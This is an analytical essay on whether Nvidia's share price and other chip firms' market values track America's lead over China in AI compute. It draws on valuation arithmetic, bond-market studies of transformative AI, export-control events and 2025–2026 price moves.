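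Investors may already have allowed for this. Even when Nvidia's shares were at a record in October, their price was near a multi-year low relative to profits, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). CryptoPotato's *Nvidia Is Firing on All Cylinders* (2026) put the price after the November fall at around ten times next year's expected profit. It also repeats a social media claim that Nvidia expects revenue of about $750 billion next year, but no better source confirms this.

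### Different beliefs behind one price

Starting from Nvidia's present revenue, with a 53% margin, 4% growth and a 9% required return, the formula values the company at $4.8 trillion. (This is close to Damodaran's estimate, but only by coincidence, because he used a fuller method.) Nvidia's actual market value is 30% below the formula's figure. Each row of the table changes one assumption by enough to explain the whole difference.

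| Assumption | Value that gives $4.8 trillion | Value that gives $3.35 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $463 billion | $324 billion |
| Net margin | 53% | 37% |
| Cost of equity | 9% | 11.1% |
| Growth forever | 4% | about 1.75% |
| Chance that the business becomes worthless | 0 | 30% |
| Share of profit that reaches shareholders as cash | 94% | 66% |

Nobody can tell from the price which of these assumptions investors are making, but it is most likely a mixture. A 10% cost of equity and a 45% margin would together give a value of about $3.4 trillion, and both are plausible for a company with powerful customers and an unsettled management.

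CryptoPotato reports that Nvidia's free cash flow, the cash left after running and investing in the business, was $43.8 billion in the latest quarter. That is 67% of its net income, almost exactly the share in the last row that would explain the price. Fast-growing companies often have to pay suppliers well before customers pay them, so the share should recover when growth slows. If it doesn't, the formula has been overvaluing Nvidia.

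A share price also doesn't show how likely investors think each outcome is, because expected profit is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A 40% chance that Nvidia is worth $7 trillion and a 60% chance that it is worth $0.9 trillion average out at about $3.3 trillion, the same as if it were almost certain to be worth $3.3 trillion. An investor who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will transform the economy could therefore pay the same price as one who expects Nvidia to be a steady chip business with decent profits.

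The return investors require, called the cost of equity, can also change without any news about chips. In October Nvidia's shares were worth $5.8 trillion. The same calculation, using the latest revenue, gives that value with a cost of equity of about 8.1%. A rise to 11.1% would account for the whole fall. That is a big change for two months, and investors probably lowered their profit forecasts too. But a fall in the share price alone doesn't show that anyone expects Nvidia to sell fewer chips.

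### What bond markets suggest about transformative AI

Bonds offer a partial way around this problem. A government bond pays fixed sums, so its price depends on the return investors require, not on any company's profits. Economists have used bond prices to study whether investors expect *transformative AI*, AI that would speed up economic growth several times over or put humanity's survival at risk.

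*Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, argues that people have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in future or expect to be dead. Either belief would reduce saving, so borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after inflation) to attract money.

In a standard formula, the real interest rate is roughly the rate at which people discount the future, plus the growth rate of their consumption multiplied by a factor for how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. With a discount rate of 1%, growth of 2% and a factor of 1, the real rate is about 3%. If people saw a 10% chance that growth would jump to 30%, the rate would be about 5.3%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points.

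The theory only helps if interest rates follow expected growth, which some earlier research had disputed. Chow and his co-authors tested this across countries, using surveys of expected inflation to calculate real rates, and found that long-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. In a January 2023 essay, they concluded that long-term rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within 30 years. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a signal because faster growth would raise both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them, which have opposite effects on share prices.

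In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In their model, this means that investors lowered their growth forecasts, thought extreme outcomes less likely, or both. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the fall.

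This finding is harder to interpret than the first. Investors knew that new models were coming, so a fall in yields might show only that a release was less impressive than they expected. There were also few major releases in two years, and many other things move bond yields within a few weeks.

Both studies also predate the rise in interest rates that Damodaran describes. Chow and his co-authors would expect rates to rise if investors had begun to take transformative AI seriously. But inflation, government deficits and borrowing for data centres can also raise rates, so the rise is weak evidence by itself.

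Nvidia's price doesn't require investors to expect a transformed economy. Its December value requires yearly revenue of $324 to $454 billion, which Nvidia is already earning. Such expectations are easier to find in the valuations of other companies. Damodaran estimated in a CNBC-TV18 interview, reported by Mint, that the $26 trillion AI market described in SpaceX's prospectus would require about half of all white-collar workers to lose their jobs.

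## Does a chip firm's value show which country leads in compute?

A country's lead in compute depends on who ends up with the chips, but Nvidia's market value depends on the profit investors expect from them, whoever the buyer is. Export controls have sometimes pushed the two in opposite directions.

### Why value and lead come apart

If Nvidia sells 100,000 B300s at $40,000 each, it takes in $4 billion whoever buys them, and the buyer gains 230,000 H100e of compute. If an American hyperscaler buys the chips, the American lead over China in owned compute at the end of 2025, including the median estimate for smuggling, rises from 8.6:1 to 8.7:1. If Chinese companies could buy them, the lead would fall to 7.5:1. Apart from the legal risk of selling to China, Nvidia's shareholders have no reason to prefer the American buyer.

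Even Nvidia's published sales figures are a poor guide to where its chips go. In the year to January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18% of its revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of sales. According to wallstreet-online's *NVIDIA*, the company stopped reporting its Singapore revenue separately the following year.

Google's chips cause the opposite problem, because they add to the American lead but not to Nvidia's value. At the end of 2025 Google owned almost 4 million H100e of its own TPUs. At the B300's price per H100e, the same computing power from Nvidia would have cost about $70 billion. If Google and Amazon replaced more of their Nvidia chips with their own, American compute could grow faster while Nvidia's market value fell. The share prices of Broadcom and Google's parent, Alphabet, reflect some of the TPUs' value, but Alphabet's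 price also reflects search, YouTube and its other businesses.

Market values are mostly missing for China's side of the comparison. Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, has no listed shares because its employees own it. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, is listed. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe*, reports that SMIC's profit rose 123% in the third quarter of 2026 and its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. But SMIC also makes chips for phones, cars and appliances, so its market value is a poor substitute for Huawei's.

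Firms outside the United States and China also account for a large part of the industry's value. TSMC is Taiwanese. SK Hynix and Samsung, which make most of the memory for American AI chips, are South Korean. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, is Dutch. TSMC alone was worth more than $1 trillion in 2025. If chip firms' values tracked national compute, Taiwan would be one of the leading countries. But Epoch AI's estimates of where chips end up put the combined share of all countries other than the United States and China at about 18% of the compute added since 2022.

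### How do export controls affect Nvidia's value?

Export controls are meant to widen the American lead by stopping Nvidia from selling some chips to China. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $17.1 billion from China, including Hong Kong, or 13% of its total. Some of that came from products the controls don't cover, such as those for video games. According to Mint, Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

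The breakeven formula gives a rough estimate of what this market is worth to shareholders. With the same margin, growth rate and required return as before, each dollar of lasting yearly revenue adds about $10 to Nvidia's value. Losing $17.1 billion of revenue a year forever would therefore lower Nvidia's value by about $177 billion, or 5% of its value on 4 December 2026.

The actual cost may be much smaller while chips are scarce. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, a chip that it can't sell to a customer in Beijing goes to one in Texas. The numbers below are invented, for a case in which Nvidia can make 100 chips.

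| | Demand outside China | Demand in China | Sold without controls | Sold with controls | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce | 120 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Chips are plentiful | 90 | 20 | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Nvidia's results fit the first row. Its revenue doubled in a year in which it sold very little to China. Its shares also closed almost unchanged the day after President Trump said in December 2025 that it could sell H200s there, so investors seemed unimpressed. They may have doubted, with good reason, that Beijing would allow the imports.

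The argument that export controls cost Nvidia almost nothing has two weaknesses. First, a chip designed for China can't easily be sold elsewhere. When the H20 became unsaleable in 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments. Second, most of Nvidia's value depends on profits many years away, when chips may be plentiful. wallstreet-online reports that Nvidia's supply contracts grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, mainly because it agreed to buy memory for several years ahead. If demand falls short of those contracts, having China as an additional market would be worth a lot.

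He Weiwen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Chinese think tank, told Ma of the state-owned Global Times that in the longer term, broader restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips and make American chipmakers less competitive. Nvidia makes the same argument, and both have an interest in looser controls. The argument seems right about Nvidia's sales, but whether it is right about the compute lead depends on how quickly Chinese factories can grow, and they are unlikely to come close to replacing Nvidia's chips before 2030.

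Tighter export controls can raise the American lead and lower Nvidia's value, and looser controls can do the reverse. The shortage makes the effect on Nvidia's value small for now, but it wouldn't make that value rise with the lead.

### What are Chinese chip designers worth?

Several of Huawei's smaller rivals are publicly traded. The best known are Cambricon, which designs AI chips, Moore Threads, which designs GPUs, and Hygon, which sells ordinary processors and AI chips. Moore Threads began trading in Shanghai on 5 December 2025, so that month is a convenient date for comparing all three with Nvidia.

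| | Market value, early December 2025 | H100e sold in 2025 | Value per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about $4.4 trillion | about 8 million | about $550,000 |
| Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads | about $190 billion | at most about 200,000 | at least $950,000 |

The Chinese total consists of roughly $80 billion for Cambricon, $70 billion for Hygon and $40 billion for Moore Threads. The shipment figures are rough. Nvidia's 8 million is about two thirds of the roughly 12 million H100e that all companies sold in 2025, based on Epoch AI's growth rate. The Chinese firms' 200,000 is the remainder of ChinaTalk's estimate after subtracting Huawei. It covers all nine other designers and includes chips from earlier years. The three firms' true 2025 sales were almost certainly lower, which would make their value per H100e even higher.

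On these numbers, investors paid nearly twice as much for a unit of Chinese computing power as for a unit of Nvidia's, although Nvidia had better chips, better software and far larger profits.

Chinese chip designers have a protected market. American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing has kept out most of the H200s. The designers can charge more because their buyers have little choice. If Epoch AI's assumed price for the Ascend 950DT is right, a Chinese customer pays about $40,000 per H100e, more than twice the B300's price per H100e.

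Investors also expected fast growth. Cambricon forecast revenue of 6 to 7 billion yuan for 2025, at least five times its 2024 figure. If investors expected sales to grow fivefold in the next year for the Chinese firms and threefold for Nvidia, market value per H100e of next year's sales would be about the same for both, at $180,000 to $190,000.

Nvidia's part of that growth happened. Epoch AI expects the company to make 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026. The Chinese part probably didn't happen, since Epoch AI's estimates imply only about 220,000 H100 equivalents from all Chinese designers other than Huawei.

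Two other reasons for a high value per chip have little to do with AI chips. Hygon earns most of its money from ordinary processors, so dividing its whole value by its number of AI chips overstates the value of each one. Moore Threads sold only about 15% of its shares to the public, which left many buyers competing for few shares. The price rose from 114 yuan to 600 on the first day, which raised the company's value per H100e about fivefold with no change in its chip output.

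Nvidia's value per H100e hasn't been stable either. It fell by almost three quarters in a year, to about $146,000 on 4 December 2026 ($3.35 trillion divided by 23 million H100e). Over the same year, Nvidia's output grew relative to that of Chinese firms, and the American lead in owned compute probably grew too. At $146,000 per H100e, all the AI chips that China's smaller designers make in 2026 would justify a combined value of about $32 billion, less than Moore Threads alone was worth on its first day of trading.

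In December 2025, market values would have put the lead at 23 to 1 ($4.4 trillion against $190 billion). The same firms' chip sales differed by a factor of at least 40, and the two countries' usable compute by a factor of perhaps 4 to 7. The first two ratios leave out Huawei, and all three measure different things, so there was no reason to expect them to match.

### Four price events

Nvidia's share price has reacted sharply to several pieces of news since the start of 2025. The table shows four of them, with the price change at the close of the first trading day when investors could respond.

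| News | Trading day | Nvidia's shares | What changed in anyone's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models attract worldwide attention | 27 January 2025 | −17% | Nothing |
| Washington requires a licence for the H20 | 16 April 2025 | −6.9% | H20 shipments to China stopped |
| Jensen Huang resigns | 12 November 2026 | −4.3% | Nothing |
| Nvidia reports record results | 18 November 2026 | −2.9% | Nothing that day, but shipments had beaten forecasts |

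#### DeepSeek

Nvidia lost about $590 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier and published the computing time used to train its V3 model a month earlier. Investors apparently concluded that customers would buy fewer chips if good models needed so few. By the breakeven formula, the fall was equivalent to a permanent loss of $57 billion in yearly revenue, or 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended the day before.

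That forecast was badly wrong. Nvidia's data-centre revenue roughly tripled, from $35.6 billion in the quarter that had just ended to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026.

The fall in share price could still have reflected the lead becoming less important. If cheap training had made compute matter less, the American lead would have mattered less without shrinking. But demand for chips could also have weakened for other reasons, and we can't tell the two apart from a chip firm's share price.

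#### The H20 licence rule

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia announced this after trading closed on 15 April, and its market value fell by about $188 billion the next day. American shares fell about 2% that day, which would explain roughly $60 billion of the loss. The remaining loss of about $130 billion is about three quarters of the loss the formula gives if Nvidia permanently lost all its Chinese revenue.

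Nvidia later said that the rule had stopped it from shipping $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 200,000 chips, or 30,000 H100e by arithmetic speed or 250,000 by memory bandwidth. Of the four events, only this one directly changed either country's supply of chips, and Nvidia's share price fell while the American lead widened.

#### Huang's resignation

The 4.3% fall on 12 November 2026 greatly understates how much investors disliked the news, because they had expected it. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 10% After Jensen Huang Resigns* traces the story to a New York Times report of 29 October about Huang's closeness to a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed. American intelligence officials suspected the executive of passing information to Beijing. The shares fell as much as 8% on 9 November, the day after Huang told staff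 about an affair, and another 9% in after-hours trading on the 11th, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the board was preparing to remove him.

On the 12th, the shares opened at $151, fell as low as $148.80 and closed at $166.19, according to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash*. A reporter would have described a crash of up to 14% in the morning but a moderate fall after the close.

Nvidia's chair said the board expected customer commitments and the product roadmap to continue without interruption. Investors might reasonably have worried about later chips, or about the deals that Huang used to arrange himself. Even then, a weaker Nvidia would not have meant a weaker American position, because its strongest competitors are also American.

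When Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the shares closed within 1% of their price on the day he left.

#### The results of 17 November

Accounts of investors' reactions to these results differ because they describe different days. Nvidia published the results on the evening of 17 November. Revenue beat analysts' forecasts by more than $6 billion, and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter was about $5 billion above theirs. The shares then rose by up to 3% in after-hours trading, according to wallstreet-online.

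The gain didn't last through 18 November, the first full day of trading. The shares rose 2.7% at first but closed 2.9% lower, according to both WFTV's *A fifth straight drop for the S&P 500 drags Wall Street* and RTTNews' *Nasdaq Regains Ground Despite Nvidia Slump But Dow Tumbles* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026) also describes an early rise that Nvidia gave up.

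The much larger fall came on 20 November, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was examining possible accounting problems at Nvidia. The shares closed 14% lower at $125.53. finanzen.at's *Nvidia Stock Plunge Wipes Out Nearly $500 Billion in One Day* (2026) puts the loss in market value at about $491 billion. Reuters could not establish which accounting issues the SEC was examining or when it began.

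So the results were followed by a small rise and then a small fall. The fall is hard to attribute to the results, because the Wall Street Journal had reported on the 17th that the SEC was investigating Nvidia, without saying what for. Dan Coatsworth, an analyst at the investment firm AJ Bell, told RTTNews that investors were concerned about how Nvidia's growth was "being financed" and how it was turning into profit and cash. Nvidia had just disclosed guarantees of up to $105 billion for a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI will use.

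The results had the best chip news of the four events. Nvidia had sold more than expected, forecast even higher sales, and begun shipping racks of its new Rubin chips. Most of that computing power will go to American companies. The Commerce Department's new rule on foreign data centres, which threatens China's rented compute, also took effect that week. But someone using Nvidia's share price to track the American lead would have concluded that the lead was collapsing.

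#### How fast can a lead change?

Nvidia's stock price jumped on Huang's return, then fell 16% by 4 December 2026. If the world's total AI compute grows 2.6 times a year, it grows by about 4% in two weeks, and both countries' shares of it change by much less.

Individual days are even noisier. On 25 November the shares were down more than 9% at one point and closed 3.9% lower, according to WSOC-TV's *Wall Street recovers most early losses as pullback in AI stocks eases*. On 2 December they fell 3% after Congress questioned Huang about whether he had helped Nvidia's chips reach China, as reported in Los Angeles Times' *Much of Wall Street rises, but Nvidia's drop keeps the stock market* (2026). Investors were more likely reacting to the risk of fines, new restrictions or another change of chief executive than to a smaller national lead. If chips did reach China that way, though, the true lead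 is smaller than open sales suggest, so the price and the lead would for once have moved in the same direction.

### What can share prices tell us?

Chip firms' share prices mostly contain information about the world market. When shares in Nvidia, its suppliers and its customers all rise, investors probably expect more spending on AI chips or have become more willing to take risks. When Nvidia's shares fall and its customers' shares rise, investors may expect Nvidia to charge less. Forecasts of total demand are also relevant to a compute lead, because the United States currently buys most of what the industry sells.

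Comparing how several firms' share prices react to the same news can also show who investors think will gain. On the morning of Huang's resignation, Nvidia was down about 8%, while AMD was up about 3% and Broadcom as much as 6%, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Sinks 8% to $159 After Jensen Huang Resigns*. Investors seem to have expected some customers to switch to Nvidia's rivals. If they had expected the world to buy fewer AI chips, all three stocks should have fallen.

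Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) gives more evidence in these closing figures from the day of Huang's return.

| Company | Connection to Nvidia | Change on 23 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | | +31.5% |
| CoreWeave | rents out Nvidia's chips | +22.3% |
| Micron | makes memory for AI chips | about +19% |
| AMD | sells competing GPUs | +6.9% |
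| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | | +9.0% |

AMD's shares rose, but less than technology shares as a whole, while a customer and a supplier rose far more. This fits the pattern of the 12th. But the sector average includes Nvidia's jump, so AMD may have done about as well as the rest of the sector.

Both reactions concern how American companies divide the market between them, so we can't learn anything about China from them. The same method could in principle be used on Chinese chip designers. If the US government tightened export controls and Cambricon's shares rose while Nvidia's fell, we could conclude that investors expected Chinese customers to buy more from Cambricon.

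The share price of a Chinese chip designer such as Cambricon could rise while China's purchases of compute fall. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of compute a year, 70 from abroad and 30 from Chinese designers. New export controls then cut the foreign supply to 10, and Chinese designers raise their output to 50. The designers' sales have grown by two thirds, so their shares should rise, but China's purchases have fallen from 100 to 60. A rise in Cambricon's share price could therefore be a sign that the controls are working.

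### How could someone test the link?

The simplest test uses days when governments changed export controls, because we know which way each change pushes the lead. If Nvidia's share price tracked the US lead, it would rise when Washington tightened the controls and fall when Washington loosened them.

| Date | Change in the controls | Expected effect on the lead | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
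| 17 October 2023 | limits extended to Nvidia's slower chips for China | wider | −4.7% |
| 16 April 2025 | licence required for the H20 | wider | −6.9% |
| 15 July 2025 | Washington says it will license the H20 | narrower | +4.0% |
| 9 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | narrower | almost unchanged |

Nvidia's market value moved in the wrong direction on three of the four days and hardly moved on the fourth. Four days are too few to prove anything, and a proper study would subtract the whole market's movement on each day. But a larger sample seems unlikely to reverse the result, because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales by design.

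Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, ran a careful version of this test on a wider group of companies. They studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls, and compared the suppliers' share returns with those expected from the movement of the wider market. The affected suppliers lost about $130 billion of market value in total, and their lending from banks, profitability and employment also fell. The study measured the cost of controls to American firms, not compute, so it supports only half of the argument, that controls meant to protect a technological lead reduce the value of the firms that supply the technology.

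Policy days can't show whether prices follow the lead over several years. For that, an analyst would need a series of estimates of the lead, *L*, for each quarter since 2022, and could then fit the equation

ln(*L* in a year's time / *L* now) = *a* + *b* × *p* + *c* × *q* + error

where *p* is the return on American chip designers' shares over the past quarter minus the return on Chinese designers' shares, and *q* is the growth in world sales of AI chips. The term *q* matters because a boom in demand raises Nvidia's price and American purchases at the same time. If prices carried information about the lead, *b* would be positive. The equation should also predict *L* better with prices than without them, in quarters that the analyst had not used to fit it.

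No published study appears to have done this, and the data would probably not support a firm answer yet. We know what happened a year later for about 15 quarters, but because those years overlap, they contain only about four independent observations. With four observations, a correlation has to be above 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates of *L* are also uncertain by a large factor, mostly because of smuggled and rented chips. China's largest designer would be missing from *p*, and Moore Threads has only a year of prices.

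The test would be easier to run on the world's total compute. Nvidia publishes revenue forecasts every quarter and its customers publish spending plans, so an analyst could check whether share prices predict chip sales better than those forecasts do. Share prices might well fail even this test, given how wrong investors were in January 2025.
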